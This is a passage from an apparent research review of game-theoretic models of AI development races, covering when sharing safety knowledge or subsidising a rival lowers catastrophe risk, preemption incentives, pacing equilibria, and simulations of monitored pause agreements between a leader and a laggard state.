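Jensen and colleagues ask which of two competitors an outsider should help. In their model, the help is cheaper computing power, which a developer can use for either performance or safety, so it is less targeted than a safety method. They find that the answer depends on why one competitor is more careful than the other.

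One competitor may be more careful than the other because it thinks safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful competitor is better for safety than subsidising its rival, provided the two disagree strongly enough about how hard safety is. If they disagree only somewhat, helping the careful one often raises the risk. If both can cause disasters, the careful one may not be the better one to subsidise, even when they disagree strongly.

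If both sides agree on how hard safety is but one expects to lose more from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the one with less to lose. The side with more to lose will not give up much safety to keep up anyway, while the other is more sensitive to pressure. This is close to the finding about small safety advances, although Jensen and colleagues reach it differently, and it holds only for some values of their parameters. They tested their claims by computing many cases and did not prove them in general.

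A laggard's reason for taking risks also affects whether it would use a safety method. If it takes risks because it has less to lose, it may still use a free method that makes its systems safer. If it thinks safety is easy, it might not bother, and evidence of danger could do more good than a method.

The same model gives some support to the view that the leader should stay well ahead. A large enough subsidy to either competitor makes disaster very unlikely, because the other can no longer compete and the subsidised one can spend more on safety. But this assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. If a more capable system is valuable in itself, the winner may keep spending on performance. When more performance makes safety much harder, moderate help that lets the laggard catch up pushes both to cut corners on safety. Helping the leader would then be better, and at the steepest trade-offs,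 helping neither would be best.

### The motive to move first

A leader's fear of its rival's carelessness can itself make the race more dangerous. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states deciding whether to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the system is safe and worth *V* to the state that deployed it. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state *D*. If the winner takes everything, moving first is worth

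π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and letting the rival move first is worth −(1 − π)*D*. The expected cost of disaster is the same in both cases, so it cancels out when a state compares them. The state moves first once *V* exceeds *I*/π, however bad the disaster would be.

If *I* is 40, *D* is 100 and π is 0.9, each state will deploy once AGI is worth more than about 44, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 56. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of disaster raises the top of this range to 67, but each state will still deploy once AGI is worth more than about 44.

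The cancellation is exact only if both states are equally likely to deploy safely. Suppose a state thinks that its own chance of a safe outcome, π_self, is higher than its rival's, π_rival. By moving first it risks a disaster with probability 1 − π_self, and by waiting it risks one with probability 1 − π_rival. The advantage of moving first is therefore

[π_self *V* − (1 − π_self)*D* − *I*] − [−(1 − π_rival)*D*] = π_self *V* − *I* + *D*(π_self − π_rival).

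Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It is the extra reason to hurry that comes from believing the rival would be more dangerous, and it grows with how harmful a disaster would be. Tan finds this reasoning in how Amodei, Musk and Altman have justified their companies' part in the race.

Safety research that reaches the rival raises π_rival and shrinks the premium. Each percentage point increase in π_rival reduces the motive to pre-empt by one hundredth of *D*. The table keeps the safer state's chance at 0.9 and the other numbers as before. Tan derives the formula only for the state that thinks it is safer, but the same formula gives the less safe state's position if that state agrees about the difference.

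| Less safe state's chance of a safe outcome | Safer state's premium | Value of AGI at which the safer state moves first | Value at which the less safe state moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30 | 11 | 117 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 33 | 63 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 44 | 44 |

If the leader is the safer state, sharing lets it wait longer. Sharing also makes a win by the laggard less dangerous. If the laggard's chance of a safe outcome rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the expected harm from a disaster after it wins falls from 40 to 20. But the laggard also becomes more willing to deploy, because its own system is less likely to fail.

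The premium depends on what each government believes, so a laggard that adopts good methods reduces it only if the leader can see that they work. Visibility is especially important if each state thinks it is the safer one, because both then have a reason to hurry. Visible improvements on both sides would reduce both premiums without either government having to admit that it was the more dangerous.

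Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find conditions in which competitors race for something they expect to leave them worse off. Their firms divide resources between speed and safety, and they enter such a race once the market is large enough. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk on one side of that market-size threshold and lowers it on the other. The effect of general aid to a rival is therefore hard to judge without knowing which side the market is on. But the result concerns resources in general, and is little guide to the effect of sharing safety methods or to a race between unequal states.

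### What a single choice leaves out

Fudenberg and Koh describe the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as static, with each side deciding only once. A real government can pause, watch what its rival does with a new method, and speed up again later. Tan's comparison also leaves out the useful option of both states waiting, because each state either deploys or lets its rival deploy. Tan accepts, though, that a leader could safely take its time if it could verify that its rival was far from ready.

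Timing also affects risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* points out that developers usually need time to build the more capable systems that a safety advance makes acceptable, and risk is lower until they do. If a laggard could apply a shared method to its existing systems within weeks but needed a year to train a more capable one, the leader would face lower risk for most of that year before its lead began to shrink.

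## Models of races that unfold over time

A state that has built a risky system can delay using it until it understands the system better, but waiting gives its rival time to catch up. Models that run over many periods can include this choice. Their results also depend on whether safety knowledge reaches both states at once or passes from the leader to the laggard.

### Deploying now or waiting to learn

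Stafford and colleagues give each state one of three levels of knowledge about a risky technology. The leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. In each period, a state either waits or deploys a version of the technology no more advanced than its own level. If nobody has won or caused a disaster by the end of the period, each state has a fixed chance of learning enough to move up a level. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

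Before that, a deployment can cause a disaster, win the race, or do neither, in which case the race continues. A state's most advanced version carries a risk of disaster, *F*, which Stafford and colleagues call the "full implementation risk". A level-2 state can instead deploy the older level-1 version, which it understands better. This is safer but less likely to win. If both states deploy, the more advanced version gets the first chance to win or cause a disaster, and the order is random if the versions are equally advanced. Each state's payoff is −1 for a disaster, −*e* for losing, where *e* is its enmity, and 0 for winning. Enmity is always below 1, so both states prefer losing to a disaster.

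In the paper's main example, each state has a 25 per cent chance of moving up a level in each period, and deployments have these odds:

| Deployment | Disaster | Nothing | Win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, most advanced version | *F* | 5% | 95% − *F* |
| Leader, older version | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Laggard, its only version | *F* | 50% | 50% − *F* |

Stafford and colleagues vary *F* and, when there are several equilibria, consider the safest one. They first set enmity at 0.3. If *F* is below about 17 per cent, both states deploy their best available version at every stage. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard finds its technology too risky and waits, while the leader uses its older version. If the laggard then caught up, both would deploy their best. Above about 20 per cent, the leader also waits, and both would use only the older version even if the laggard caught up.

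At 20 per cent, the leader starts waiting until it has mastered the technology, even though its older version is no riskier than before. It has less to fear from the laggard catching up, because a tie would no longer lead both states to deploy their most dangerous versions.

Moving from high risk to low in these results is equivalent to a safety advance that reaches both states at once. The states become bolder as *F* falls, which is risk compensation again. Stafford and colleagues do not report how the advance affects the leader and the laggard separately, but this can be calculated from their rules and parameters. The table gives the results for a race that starts with the leader ahead.

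| *F* | What the states do | Chance the race ends in disaster | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait | 4% | −0.10 | −0.27 |
| 18% | Leader uses older version, laggard waits | 9% | −0.11 | −0.35 |
| 16% | Both deploy their best | 17% | −0.18 | −0.41 |
| 5% | Both deploy their best | 5% | −0.06 | −0.33 |

A small safety advance, from 22 to 18 or 16 per cent, leaves both states worse off, and the laggard loses more. A large one, from 22 to 5 per cent, benefits the leader but still hurts the laggard. While both states wait, the laggard has a 43 per cent chance of catching up before the leader masters the technology. Once the technology is safe enough to use, the leader deploys it immediately and usually wins before the laggard learns anything more. So a shared safety advance can mainly help the leader exploit its lead.

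If both states are already deploying everything they have, further safety advances help both. As *F* falls from 16 to 5 per cent, the leader gains 0.12 and the laggard 0.08. A deployment that would have ended in disaster now ends in a win, worth 1 to the state that made it and only 1 − *e* to its rival. Most of these wins go to the leader because its more advanced version gets the first chance.

When Stafford and colleagues raise enmity to 0.6, the pattern is similar, but the states accept much more danger before holding back. By the same calculation, the laggard starts waiting only when *F* passes about 31 per cent, and tied states stop deploying their best versions only at about 34 per cent. The chance of disaster peaks at about 32 per cent, compared with 18 per cent at the lower enmity. Even when *F* is very high, the leader keeps using its older version, so the risk never falls to the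 4 per cent that two less hostile states achieve by waiting.

Stafford and colleagues conclude that safety research is more likely to reduce the danger between bitter enemies than between mild rivals, much as Modeling Cooperation found for careless and careful developers. They suggest that researchers sometimes hold back an incremental safety result until the work is far enough along to make the technology much safer. Like *Notes on risk compensation*, they see a case for concentrating on the safety of less powerful versions of the technology.

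That advice does harm when a state is already deploying its most dangerous version, because every delay keeps the risk higher than necessary. A researcher would therefore need to know which situation applies. In the example, the threshold between the two situations is 17 per cent for one level of enmity and 31 per cent for another, and nobody can measure either quantity that precisely for AI.

### The laggard that gives up and the laggard that cuts corners

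A laggard that waits will probably lose, at a cost of *e*. If it deploys a technology it barely understands, it may turn that loss into a disaster, which costs it another 1 − *e*, or into a win, which saves it *e*. Ignoring its chance of catching up later, it should cut corners when

(chance of winning) × *e* > (chance of disaster) × (1 − *e*).

A laggard that is very far behind has almost no chance of winning with what it has, so it waits even if it hates the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly cite research in which competitors who learn that they are far behind give up the prize, which lowers the risk. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces the idea of discouraged laggards back to economic models of research races from the 1980s.

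A laggard with a usable technology and strong enmity behaves differently. Stafford and colleagues call such states "capable but frustrated laggards" and compare them to runners who are too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by leaving the course. In another of their examples, states learn slowly, with a 1 per cent chance of moving up a level in each period. Suppose the laggard's technology has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 3 per cent chance of winning, values the example allows. At an enmity of 0.5, deploying it has an expected benefit of 0.015 and an expected loss of 0.055, so the laggard waits. At an enmity of 0.9, the benefit is 0.027 and the loss is 0.011, so it deploys.

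In that second case, the race becomes much safer if the laggard catches up. The chance that it ends in disaster falls from 41 per cent to 7 per cent, because a laggard that reaches level 2 can get the same performance from a version it understands, with a risk of 1 per cent per deployment instead of 11. Although the leader loses its whole lead, its payoff rises slightly, from −0.51 to −0.49.

The leader could do better by sharing safety knowledge alone. In this model, a level-2 state knows how to use the level-1 technology safely, and it could pass on that knowledge but not the ability to build the level-2 version. Stafford and colleagues do not consider such a transfer, but their rules imply that it would cut the laggard's risk per deployment from 11 to 1 per cent and raise its chance of winning from 3 to 13 per cent.

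| Enmity | Laggard before the transfer | Chance the race ends in disaster | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Waits | 6.7% to 6.9% | −0.08 to −0.30 | −0.52 to −0.31 |
| 0.9 | Cuts corners | 41% to 7% | −0.51 to −0.48 | −0.84 to −0.50 |

At an enmity of 0.5, the transfer makes the world no safer. It brings a waiting laggard into the race, and the laggard gains almost exactly what the leader loses. At 0.9, both states gain, but the laggard gains about ten times as much. The transfer mostly replaces disasters with wins for the laggard, which a leader this hostile considers only slightly better. The leader's hostility therefore limits its gain from a safer rival, even when risk falls enormously.

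The same transfer does more damage in the main example, with *F* at 18 per cent and enmity at 0.3. Before the transfer, the laggard was waiting and the leader was using its older, safer version. Once the laggard can deploy safely, the leader no longer dares to hold back, so it deploys its most advanced version immediately. The chance of disaster rises from 9 to 19 per cent, and both states are worse off. In Armstrong and colleagues' one-move model, too, strengthening a challenger can increase the danger.

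Stafford and colleagues find that their main results survive several changes to the model, including more competitors, no perfectly safe level of knowledge, and disasters that harm only the state responsible. But in every version, learning proceeds at a fixed speed. A government cannot spend more on research when it falls behind, and a leader cannot end the contest by getting far enough ahead.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that choose once between pausing and racing at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The temptation to race is greatest when the states are almost level, so the main danger in this model is not a frustrated laggard. These states have only one way to race, whereas in the model of Stafford and colleagues, a laggard that catches up gains a safer way to compete. Whether catching up calms a laggard therefore depends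 on whether it brings understanding as well as capability. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some experimental support to the idea that trailing makes people reckless. It attributes unsafe choices partly to players' fear of falling behind.

### How the size of the lead changes a bargain

A leader might also share some of its discoveries in return for the laggard staying out of the race. Stafford and Trager (2022) study such a bargain, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in *The IAEA Solution*. In their model, the leader shares general AI knowledge, and they say that they do not model investment in safety. Their results therefore cannot show what a safety method is worth, but they do show how the size of the lead changes what each side gains from a deal.

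Each state has a stock of AI knowledge that benefits it in every period. If both states have a piece of knowledge, they split its value, and if only the leader has it, the leader gets the full value. Research costs money and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Any discovery that extends the leader's knowledge may turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the winner in every later period and penalises the loser.

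Under the bargain, the laggard does no research, and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, they race. The laggard keeps learning without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one state is experimenting and the leader has already tested what it shares.

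Stafford and Trager find two effects of the gap between leader and laggard. In the "Hopeless Laggard effect", everyday AI advances bring only small benefits, and a laggard that is far enough behind drops out, so a long lead prevents a race, sometimes without any sharing. In the "Goldilocks effect", everyday advances are more valuable, so the laggard keeps doing research however far behind it is, and a bargain may be possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

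The range of gaps at which both states prefer the bargain can be narrow. In the paper's numerical example, a state that does research makes a discovery in 40 per cent of periods, and each discovery that extends the leader's knowledge has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative AI. The winner then gains 1 in every later period and the loser loses 4. Both states prefer the bargain only when the gap is two discoveries. The laggard prefers to race when the gap is one, and the leader refuses to share when it is three or more.

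The pattern follows from the laggard's chances of winning an open race, which under those parameters are about 35 per cent from one discovery behind, 24 per cent from two and 17 per cent from three. As the gap widens, the laggard gives up less by staying out, and the leader is less likely to lose a race. The laggard's gain from the deal therefore rises with the lead while the leader's gain falls, even though a leader far ahead could share at little risk.

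Reducing the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 per period does not produce a deal. The laggard would accept one at any gap, but the leader would never offer one because it shares only when it is sufficiently worried about losing.

Accidents can change this if they are harmful enough and everyday AI is not too valuable. The leader will then share even with a laggard that has almost no chance of winning, just to stop it from experimenting. The shared hazard thus gives a leader with a very long lead a reason to cooperate that does not depend on the race.

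The leader may also be less reluctant to share safety knowledge than the knowledge in this model. Here, withholding a discovery doubles its value to the leader, who does not have to split the benefit. But a method for preventing accidents usually works just as well for its owner after a rival adopts it. The limit at a gap of three might therefore disappear for safety knowledge, although this cannot be confirmed with the model. The limit would return if the method also let the laggard advance faster.

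Stafford and Trager also compare sharing knowledge with paying the laggard to stay out of the race. Payments let the gap grow, and once the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the money from the start. Regular transfers of knowledge keep the laggard close enough to return to the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal. That makes the deal more credible to the laggard, but the leader can never turn its lead into complete security.

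### A leader that waits for safety to catch up

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models safety knowledge as a threshold that rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. Two firms choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to a maximum speed of 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any moment. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

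In the racing equilibrium, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader stops at or above the threshold while the follower keeps racing. If the follower draws level when they are not too far above the threshold, both wait for safety to catch up and then advance along the threshold together. If safety is too far behind, the leader races even in this equilibrium, because waiting would take too long and the danger would continue throughout the pause.

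Which equilibria can exist depends on how the danger compares with the growth firms gain by racing. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it. If both firms race instead of keeping to the threshold, each gains extra growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β). The firms can sustain pacing if the danger outweighs that gain. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)α, and racing is no longer an equilibrium if the danger outweighs this larger loss.

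Suppose α is 2, β is 1, and the chance of disaster is a constant 0.3 per unit of time above the threshold. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. At three-quarters of that speed, the cut-offs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium. At nine-tenths, the cut-offs are 0.1 and 0.2, and racing is no longer an equilibrium.

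Faster safety progress has opposing effects on the incentive for restraint. It makes racing less dangerous, because the firms do not pull as far ahead of the threshold, and this weakens the incentive. But it also lets a firm that keeps to the threshold grow faster, so the firm gives up less by holding back. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first, as long as risk does not rise at an increasing rate above the threshold.

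But faster safety progress does not always eliminate racing. If risk starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, firms that race only slightly faster than safety advances face little danger for a long time. With the same α and β and the discount rate of 3 from the paper's examples, racing remains an equilibrium at any speed of safety progress if risk rises by 3 for each unit of distance. Fast safety progress would make pacing possible in that case, but the firms could still get stuck in a race.

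In one example, both equilibria exist and the leader starts exactly at the threshold, slightly ahead of the follower. If the leader slows down and the follower joins it after catching up, both stay safe permanently. If the follower keeps racing, slowing down gives the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. The difference is only about 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to stop the leader from slowing down alone.

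#### Which firm lacks safety knowledge

In the pacing equilibrium, a lack of safety knowledge holds back the leader. The follower has not reached the point where the leader stopped, so it develops at full speed whatever happens to the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh do not draw a conclusion about who gains from safety research, but their model implies that new safety knowledge lets the leader advance immediately and does not speed up the follower.

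In the same example, the leader is at a capability of 0.2, exactly on the threshold, and the follower is at 0.1. If a single breakthrough raises the threshold to 0.3 and safety then advances at its usual speed, the leader's expected profit rises by about 12 per cent and the follower's by about 2 per cent. In absolute terms, the leader gains nearly six times as much as the follower.

The follower gains more if better safety prospects lead the firms to switch from racing to pacing. In the example, that switch raises the follower's expected profit by 36 per cent and the leader's by 7 per cent. Both firms avoid the danger, but the follower also catches up while the leader holds back. A leader worried about its position would welcome the breakthrough but might still resist the slower race that made it useful.

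Fudenberg and Koh prove that, at a given distance above the threshold, a larger lead can make the leader unwilling to stop but never makes it more willing. A leader that pauses with a larger lead gives up more growth before the follower catches up and joins in. In the example, once the leader is about 0.29 ahead at the threshold, it does better by racing forever than by pacing. This complicates Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead gives the United States room for safety work, because a leader that cares only about its own payoff may not use that room.

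Pacing also requires each side to know what the other is doing. If firms can hide new systems until they deploy them, a firm can race in secret and build up a lasting advantage before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing can then be sustained only if this delay is short. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm would prefer to stop second if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. Safety cooperation that also revealed each side's progress could therefore help both, even if the shared methods were of little use to one of them.

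### Public research and private transfers

The leader tends to gain most when new safety knowledge reaches both sides at once and the leader can use it first. This happens in Fudenberg and Koh's model when a breakthrough raises the threshold during a paced race. It also happens in the model of Stafford and colleagues when *F* falls far enough for the leader to deploy its better technology before the laggard catches up. Published research that solves a problem for the most advanced systems is probably the closest real equivalent.

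By contrast, when the leader shares safety research privately with the laggard, the laggard gains more than the leader in every transfer calculated above that benefits either of them. As in the worked example with fixed limits, the leader gains only if the laggard was already taking the risk. The leader's gain also requires that the laggard's accidents endanger the leader, which Stafford and colleagues assume and Fudenberg and Koh do not.

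The models also disagree about which side is more cautious. In one case that Roussel and colleagues identify, which resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a frontrunner that fears catastrophe and is confident of winning pauses, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake it. In the low-enmity example of Stafford and colleagues, the laggard holds back first because its less developed technology offers a poor chance of winning for the same risk. A long lead does not settle which description fits a given rival, because it may have discouraged the laggard or left it with nothing to lose by gambling.

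## Simulations of a leader and a follower with different safety knowledge

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* simulates a race between two states, a leader and a laggard, whose safety knowledge can grow at different speeds. The simulations show how much of the danger comes from each state's systems and how that share changes when the laggard learns more. They report the risk to the world, not the gain to each state, but the division of that gain can be worked out from Gan's payoffs.

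### How capability and safety knowledge grow

The race starts when the leader has an AI that can automate the engineering work of building AI. It ends with an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan measures capability, *F*, from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. The leader has computing power *K*, which doubles every six months, and spends a share *x* of it on capability research, a share *s* on safety research and the rest on serving customers. Its capability grows at the rate

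d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*).

Four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research, because of the square root. The term φ(*F*) rises tenfold over the race, because more capable AI is better at AI research. At full speed, the leader puts half its computing power into capability research and 5 per cent into safety, and finishes in 18 months. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 of those months.

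Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*:

d*S*/d*t* = σ × [0.5 + 0.5√(*s*/0.05)].

At the usual safety share of 5 per cent, the bracket equals 1, and *S* grows by σ = 0.086 a month. The chance per month of a catastrophe, if none has happened yet, is about

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the danger of operating a system of a given capability, and *k* is the danger of each step to a more capable one. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. A year of ordinary safety research reduces the danger of every later system by about 64 per cent.

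The laggard starts six months behind and progresses in two ways:

d*F*_lag/d*t* = own research + 0.106 × (*F* − *F*_lag).

The second term is what the laggard learns from the leader, which closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and supplies 81 per cent of the laggard's initial progress. Its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's speed when the two have the same capability on the same date. If the leader stopped, the laggard would have less to copy as the gap closed, so it would need 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

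The laggard's safety knowledge grows at half the leader's ordinary rate. After 18 months of racing, a system of the same capability, advancing at the same pace, is therefore about 2.2 times as dangerous in the laggard's hands as in the leader's. In these equations, capability leaks from the leader to the laggard, but safety knowledge does not unless Gan adds a transfer. In practice, a laggard that copied the leader's models or published methods would probably pick up some safety techniques too.

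### Where the numbers come from

Few of these inputs are measurements. The 18 months and a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe if the leader races alone come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from August 2026. It gives both figures as examples and says its authors are highly uncertain about the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment. It also supposes that strict risk assessments could cut the risk to around 40 per cent. Gan models these assessments as a 12-month pause at the start of the race and chooses σ to reproduce that reduction.

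The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan assumes a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, and chooses the laggard's research speed and rate of copying to fit. The 81 per cent share for copying therefore follows from these estimates rather than from observation. In a simpler version with constant research speeds, a 12-month catch-up time implies a share of 94 per cent if the lead is four months and 58 per cent if it is eight.

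Gan assumes that the laggard learns about safety at half speed, and the paper offers no evidence for this. The value of safety research in general is almost as uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which models a single developer, notes that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), on competing laboratories, uses the same basic equations and inputs, so agreement between these papers does not independently support the numbers.

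### A safer laggard matters more to a restrained leader

Gan calculates how often each state's systems would cause the first catastrophe under different policies for the leader. The laggard races in every case. The table's middle three columns are based on the assumption that all danger ends when either state reaches the top of the capability scale. The last column is calculated without that assumption, and both states continue to the top. A compute floor limits the computing power available for capability research by reserving minimum shares for customers and safety research. The minimum for safety here is 25 per cent.

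| Leader's policy | Total risk | From leader's systems | From laggard's systems | Total risk if both finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Compute floor, 5% for capability research | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Compute floor, 0.85% for capability research | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
| Monthly cap on the leader's risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

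In a full-speed race, the laggard's systems account for only 13 points of the 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. Making them perfectly safe would lower the risk the leader faces by only 5 points, because the leader's own systems carry a 75 per cent risk when it races alone. In most of the cases where the laggard would have caused the first catastrophe, the leader would have caused one later anyway.

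Under the 5 per cent compute floor, which has the lowest risk of the floors Gan tries, the laggard accounts for 31 of the 41 percentage points of risk. Gan's equations imply a risk of about 12 per cent from the leader's systems alone, so a perfectly safe laggard would cut the total by about 29 points, nearly six times as much as in the race. A leader therefore gains much more from improving its rival's safety once it has reduced its own risk.

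Restraint can also expose the leader to more danger from the laggard. The monthly risk cap slows the leader late in the race, when systems are most dangerous, and lets the laggard catch up while it still knows much less about safety. The strictest compute floor has a similar effect because it stretches the leader's race to 47 months. Under that floor, the leader's own systems cause few catastrophes, but total risk is higher than under the milder floor. The laggard's safety also matters most under these two policies.

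A longer lead reduces risk most when the leader uses it to pause for longer. When Gan halves the rate at which the laggard copies the leader, catch-up time rises from 12 to 14.9 months. If the leader still pauses for 12 months, total risk falls from 29 to 25 per cent. If it extends the pause as far as the longer lead allows, risk falls to 18 per cent. Better protection of capability secrets can therefore add to the benefit of sharing safety methods.

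### Two assumptions about when the danger ends

Under the first assumption, which Gan calls "first-arrival closure", the first state to finish ends the danger from both, for example by intervening to stop the other's programme. Under "independent closure", each state's systems remain dangerous until that state finishes its own race. The choice between these assumptions changes the results more than most of the policies do. A 24-month pause by both states leaves a 7 per cent risk under the first assumption and 79 per cent under the second, because under the second the laggard still has to pass through the most dangerous stage.

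In the paper on laboratories, Gan suggests that danger might end at the top of the scale because an AI still under control could help align its successors. That would explain why the leader's own systems become safe, but a foreign laggard's systems would become safe only if the laggard accepted the help or the leader could force it to stop. Independent closure therefore seems the better guide to sharing safety knowledge between states that do not control each other.

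Gan uses independent closure to test what happens when the laggard learns more about safety:

| Leader's policy | Laggard learns at half the leader's ordinary rate | Laggard learns at the leader's ordinary rate | Laggard learns at half the rate and adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Longest leader pause with safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
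| Compute floor, 7.7% for capability research | 90% | 51% | 35% |

With equal safety learning, the combined risk from the race is still 94 per cent because the leader remains so dangerous. Two independent programmes with a 75 per cent risk each would have a combined risk of 1 − 0.25² = 94 per cent. The laggard's own risk falls substantially, but this lowers the combined risk by only 5 points, from 99 to 94 per cent.

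The last two columns agree in a race because half of the leader's ordinary progress exactly makes up for the laggard's slower learning. They differ when the leader holds back, because it moves its capability researchers' computing power into safety and learns about 2.2 times as fast as usual. A laggard that adopts half of that progress and adds its own learns about 1.6 times as fast as a leader in a race. Restraint therefore gives the leader more safety knowledge to share, as well as making sharing more worthwhile.

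These estimates probably overstate what a transfer could do, because in the simulations the laggard adopts the knowledge immediately and at no cost, and methods that protect today's systems protect much more capable ones equally well. In the single-developer model, Gan finds that a 12-month safety pause at the start cuts risk by 60 points if the knowledge keeps its full value, and by 44 points if half of it stops being useful by the end of the race. A laggard that received methods designed for different systems could face a similar loss.

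### Matched safety research during a pause

The two states could instead agree to pause capability research while continuing to work on safety. Gan models the main obstacle, which is that each may secretly resume. Let *C* be a state's payoff from cooperation before the cost of monitoring, *T* its payoff from a successful secret advance and *R* its payoff from an open race. If monitoring would produce *m* findings per month and the other state has *w* months in which to respond, cheating does not pay as long as

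*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]/*w*.

Neither state will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating. In the main example, *C* is 2.5, *T* is 3.2, *R* is 1 and each unit of monitoring costs each state 27. Enough monitoring is then worth its cost to both states only while the laggard would need at least 6.89 months to catch up secretly.

Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme started later would catch up sooner. The laggard's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years, even though the capability gap stays the same. The agreement stops working after month 18.9, when the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months.

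Gan then supposes that the agreement also requires the laggard to match the leader's safety research. In a 36-month pause, this lowers the total risk from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent under first-arrival closure, a cut of 32 per cent. The lower risk makes cooperation more valuable to both states and cheating less tempting. A response time of 5.44 months is then enough, and cooperation remains possible until month 25.5.

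That extension depends on Gan applying the simulation's 32 per cent cut to a higher starting risk. The bargaining example assumes a 10 per cent risk under cooperation, rather than the simulation's 2.3 per cent, so the cut removes 3.2 points instead of 0.7. Gan estimates that each point removed extends cooperation by about two months, so a cut of 0.7 points would extend it only to about month 20.

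The case for matching is stronger if progress is slower. When the full-speed race takes 36 months instead of 18, a 36-month pause leaves a risk of 10.3 per cent, of which 8.9 points come from the laggard's systems. Matched safety research reduces the total to 1.5 per cent. This simulated cut of 8.8 points is about as large as the one in the bargaining example. Cooperation remains possible until month 31.7 instead of 19.1. The example does not apply after month 31.7, because the pause would then end before a cheating laggard could catch up.

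Gan also assumes that matching makes only cooperation safer, and that a laggard that breaks the agreement returns to its own safety programme. But the laggard would keep what it had learned. If that knowledge lowers the risk by the same 3.2 points whether the states cooperate, race or cheat, cooperation becomes no more attractive relative to a race, while a successful secret advance becomes safer and so more tempting. By Gan's formulas, the agreement would then end at about month 17, sooner than without matching. Methods that work only under joint supervision would avoid this problem, but most published research would not.

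Using the simulated risks throughout changes the dates again. When a race carries an 80 per cent risk, a leader that caught the laggard cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to resume would not be credible. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. The dates have little support, so the useful result is the direction in which each assumption moves the agreement.

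### How the division of control affects the gain

With Gan's values of 1 for survival and 4 for full control, a state that expects a share χ of control has 1 + 4χ to lose in a catastrophe. Cooperation lowers the risk of catastrophe from 40 to 10 per cent and saves 0.6 in development costs, so before paying for monitoring, each state gains

0.3 × (1 + 4χ) + 0.6.

Gan keeps each state's share the same in cooperation and in an open race. The table shows the formula's results for the shares tested in the paper.

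| Leader's share of control | Leader's gain from cooperating | Laggard's gain from cooperating | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1.44 | 1.56 | 25.7 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 18.9 |
| 55% | 1.56 | 1.44 | 10.8 |
| 60% | 1.62 | 1.38 | 2.9 |

When the leader gets a larger share of the gains, the laggard has less to lose in a catastrophe and more to win by cheating. The laggard will therefore pay for less monitoring when the leader needs more. The gains change only slightly, but an agreement that would have lasted a year and a half ends almost as soon as it begins.

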